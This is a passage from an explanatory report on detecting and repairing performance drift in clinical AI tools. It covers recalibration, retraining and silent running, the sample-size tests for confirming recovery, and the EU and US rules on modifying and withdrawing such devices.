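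Bad labels could also explain the alarm in round 10. The researchers had reversed 80% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative ones, so any model would have appeared to fail on that batch. The model in use, from round 9, had a sensitivity of 82.4% on the golden dataset. A team that saw this alarm should check the labels before concluding that it had no safe model, and should keep the corrupted batch out of future training. The simulation added every batch to the training data whatever the decision, so by the end just over half of the data was corrupt.

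In a second demonstration, on software that outlines brain tumours, an alarm sounded whenever the candidate's score on one batch was lower than on the batch before. In round 9, the candidate failed and its average overlap with the experts' outlines fell from 0.910 to 0.900, which was enough to signal that no safe model was available. With about 200 patients in a batch, chance often produces a difference that small, so an alarm that can lead to withdrawal needs a margin for sampling error.

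### Repairing the model

The right repair depends on what went wrong.

| Repair | When it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data feed | A unit, code or field has changed | The patients themselves have changed |
| Recalibrate | The outcome has become rarer or more common | The model no longer ranks patients well |
| Set a new threshold | Scores have shifted but their order is sound | The model no longer ranks patients well |
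| Retrain | The inputs now mean something different | There are too few new labelled cases |
| Roll back to an earlier version | An update caused the decline | The earlier version would also fail on today's patients |

Recalibration changes the predicted risks without changing the order of the patients. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for a group of similar patients, but only 10% now have the outcome. Their odds should be 0.11 instead of 0.25, so the team multiplies every patient's odds by 0.44. A predicted risk of 20% becomes 10%, and a risk of 50% becomes 31%. The AUC stays the same, so recalibration can't fix a model that is poor at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones.

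Changing the threshold has the same limit. Michigan could have raised its alert threshold until the number of alerts returned to normal. Across the 24 hospitals, that would have meant suppressing about 30% of the alerts three weeks into the pandemic. Nurses would have had less to do, but if COVID-19 patients were getting higher scores than patients with bacterial sepsis, the hospital would have suppressed the wrong alerts. In AEGIS, by contrast, the rejected sepsis model's sensitivity had fallen to 42.8%, but its specificity was 99.9% and its AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.922 at the start. It flagged far too few patients but ranked them nearly as well as before, so a lower threshold would probably have restored most of its sensitivity.

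Retraining can fix more but takes longer, because the model needs data from patients treated after the change. In April 2020, no hospital had enough COVID-19 cases with known outcomes to retrain a model. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, warn that some changes can't be corrected until such data accumulate, and that updating may never restore acceptable performance. A team should therefore set a date for retiring the model for good if no repair has worked by then. After retraining, the diagnostic tool would also need retesting in the three specialties where nothing was wrong.

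Restoring the old version is the quickest repair if the hospital still has it. But if the vendor updated the tool because a laboratory had changed its test, the old version will misread the new results.

### Showing that the benchmark is restored

One good month after a repair does not prove that the repair worked, any more than one bad month proves lasting decline. If the repair did nothing and the tool's true accuracy were still 84%, the tool would score 90% or more by chance in about 6% of months.

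The team therefore needs the stricter test that assumes accuracy is 87% or lower until the data refute it. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing if true accuracy is 90%, the number of cases is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.87 × 0.13) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.03]² ≈ 720.

The tool passes if it is right in at least 642 of the 720 cases (89.2%). At 100 cases a month, the test takes just over seven months.

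If the tool raises cardiologists' accuracy by five percentage points and they see 500 patients a month, waiting seven months means about 175 fewer correct diagnoses, or 25 a month. The team can find out much sooner whether the repair had any effect. If the tool makes ten errors in each of three months, that result is about 90 times as likely with a true accuracy of 90% as with 84%, but only 3.6 times as likely as with 87%. The team could therefore easily mistake a partial repair for a full one.

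Silent running can shorten the test without exposing patients to the tool's mistakes. The tool scores every patient, so the test's length depends only on how quickly the hospital can confirm diagnoses. If the hospital audits 360 cardiology cases a month instead of 100, it will have the 720 it needs in two months. The confirmed diagnoses are also more trustworthy than usual because the doctors who made them hadn't seen the tool's answer. Finlayson and colleagues recommend silent running before a model goes into a new clinical setting, and a hospital whose patients or equipment have changed is in much the same position.

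Re-scoring stored cases is faster still. If a vendor update caused the decline and the vendor has released a corrected version, the team can run that version and the last sound one on the same recent patients. Only cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong can show a difference in accuracy. If 5% of cases are like this, about 340 cases in total are enough to show that the corrected version is no more than 3 points worse, with the same error rates as before. This works only if the old version is still sound on current patients.

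The stored cases must also be ones that nobody used to design the repair, because a model does better on cases it has learned from. They should come from after the decline began. A vendor may offer the model's results on its original test set as evidence of recovery, but those patients haven't changed, so an unrepaired model would get the same results every time. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 did worse on patients from 2017 to 2019, a decline that repeating the original test would have missed. Among 100 typical intensive care patients from the later period, it missed one more of the 11 sepsis cases and wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 other patients than it would have in the earlier years.

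An old test set can also lead a team to reject a good repair. In the brain tumour demonstration, the golden dataset contained only scans from after treatment. When scans from before surgery were added to the training data, the candidates' scores on the golden dataset fell from 0.742 to 0.707, and AEGIS rejected them, although their scores on the pre-surgery scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931. A hospital that scanned mostly patients awaiting surgery might have been better off with one of the rejected models. The original test set is still useful for checking that a repair hasn't damaged something that used to work, as long as the team also tests on recent patients.

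The conditions for the diagnostic tool's return could be:

1. The team has identified the cause and shown, on affected cases, that the repair removes it.
2. The tool has passed the 87% test in cardiology on recent cases that played no part in the repair.
3. It has done no worse than before in the other three specialties.
4. A named person has approved its return, and clinicians have received a short account of what went wrong and what changed.
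5. The monitoring charts have restarted from zero, with a larger audit for the first three months.

The second condition could be looser after a simple fault. If the errors arose because a laboratory changed its units, and converting the results corrects them on the affected cases, there is little reason to keep the tool off for months. A retrained model should go through the full test, because retraining can introduce new faults that nobody is looking for. If the team never found the cause, it should require the full test and then return the tool to one specialty first.

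Explaining a repair to clinicians matters because the repair alone may not restore their trust, and a working tool doesn't help patients if clinicians ignore it. Davis, Embí and Matheny list lost trust as one consequence of letting users be the first to notice a failure, and they recommend systematic efforts to explain the correction.

### Who must act by law

A hospital can switch a tool off at any time, but it often can't repair one itself. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations. A hospital that retrained a vendor's tool could therefore become responsible for the whole product.

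In the US, the manufacturer may need the FDA's permission to repair a model. It can avoid some of the delay this causes with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews when it authorises the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. As Afdideh and colleagues explain, changes within an authorised plan need no further submission. The plans are optional, and they permit changes but don't require the manufacturer to detect a decline. A plan written for annual retraining may not cover a repair that needs a new input.

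No general US law requires hospitals to withdraw a model that falls below its benchmark. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request created no new duties.

European manufacturers must monitor each device throughout its lifetime. They must report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant increase in less serious ones that could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. The law counts a deterioration in performance as an incident, so the second duty could cover a gradual decline. But the manufacturer has to learn of the errors first, and the hospital usually holds the labels needed to detect them. The AI Act will also let manufacturers specify some changes in advance, so that a model that keeps learning doesn't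 need a new assessment after each of those changes.

Under the EU AI Act, hospitals will have to suspend a high-risk system that may endanger patients' health. The Act doesn't set a threshold in percentage points for this risk, so a hospital with written triggers for suspension will find it easier to show why it acted or didn't. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, so it will apply to most diagnostic tools.

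### What recalls and adverse-event reports can't show

Adverse-event reports may not reveal a slow loss of accuracy, even when clinicians notice many of the errors. If the cardiology tool is used on 500 patients a month, it makes about 50 errors at 90% accuracy and 80 at 84%. The extra 30 look like the 50 that clinicians already expected, so a report of any one error describes a wrong suggestion that the tool could have made before its accuracy fell. Regulators also can't calculate an error rate from the reports, because the database doesn't record how many patients the tool was used on.

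Afdideh and colleagues cite *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, which found 943 reports on 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, or little more than one per device. Drift alone isn't a reportable event, so it can appear in the database only if it leads to one.

Recalls are more informative about faults that a manufacturer has found, but in US usage a recall includes a correction made while the device stays in use, so a software recall may mean only that customers must install an update. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* counted 113 recalls affecting 40 of its 691 devices, mostly for software problems. Hospitals may have kept using the 40 recalled devices, and some of the other 651 may have lost accuracy. A manufacturer that monitors its product closely may issue more recalls than one that does no monitoring. Recalls also miss faults that exist in only one hospital,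 such as a laboratory feed with the wrong units.

Hospitals' reasons for retiring tools could fill this gap, but hospitals rarely publish them, and a published reason may simplify what happened. Michigan, for example, would count as a case of lost accuracy based only on the letter by Finlayson and colleagues, but as a case of too many alerts based only on the study by Wong and colleagues. To make such cases useful to others, a hospital should record the tool's measured performance before and after the change, the workload it caused, what replaced it, and whether the tool returned to use.
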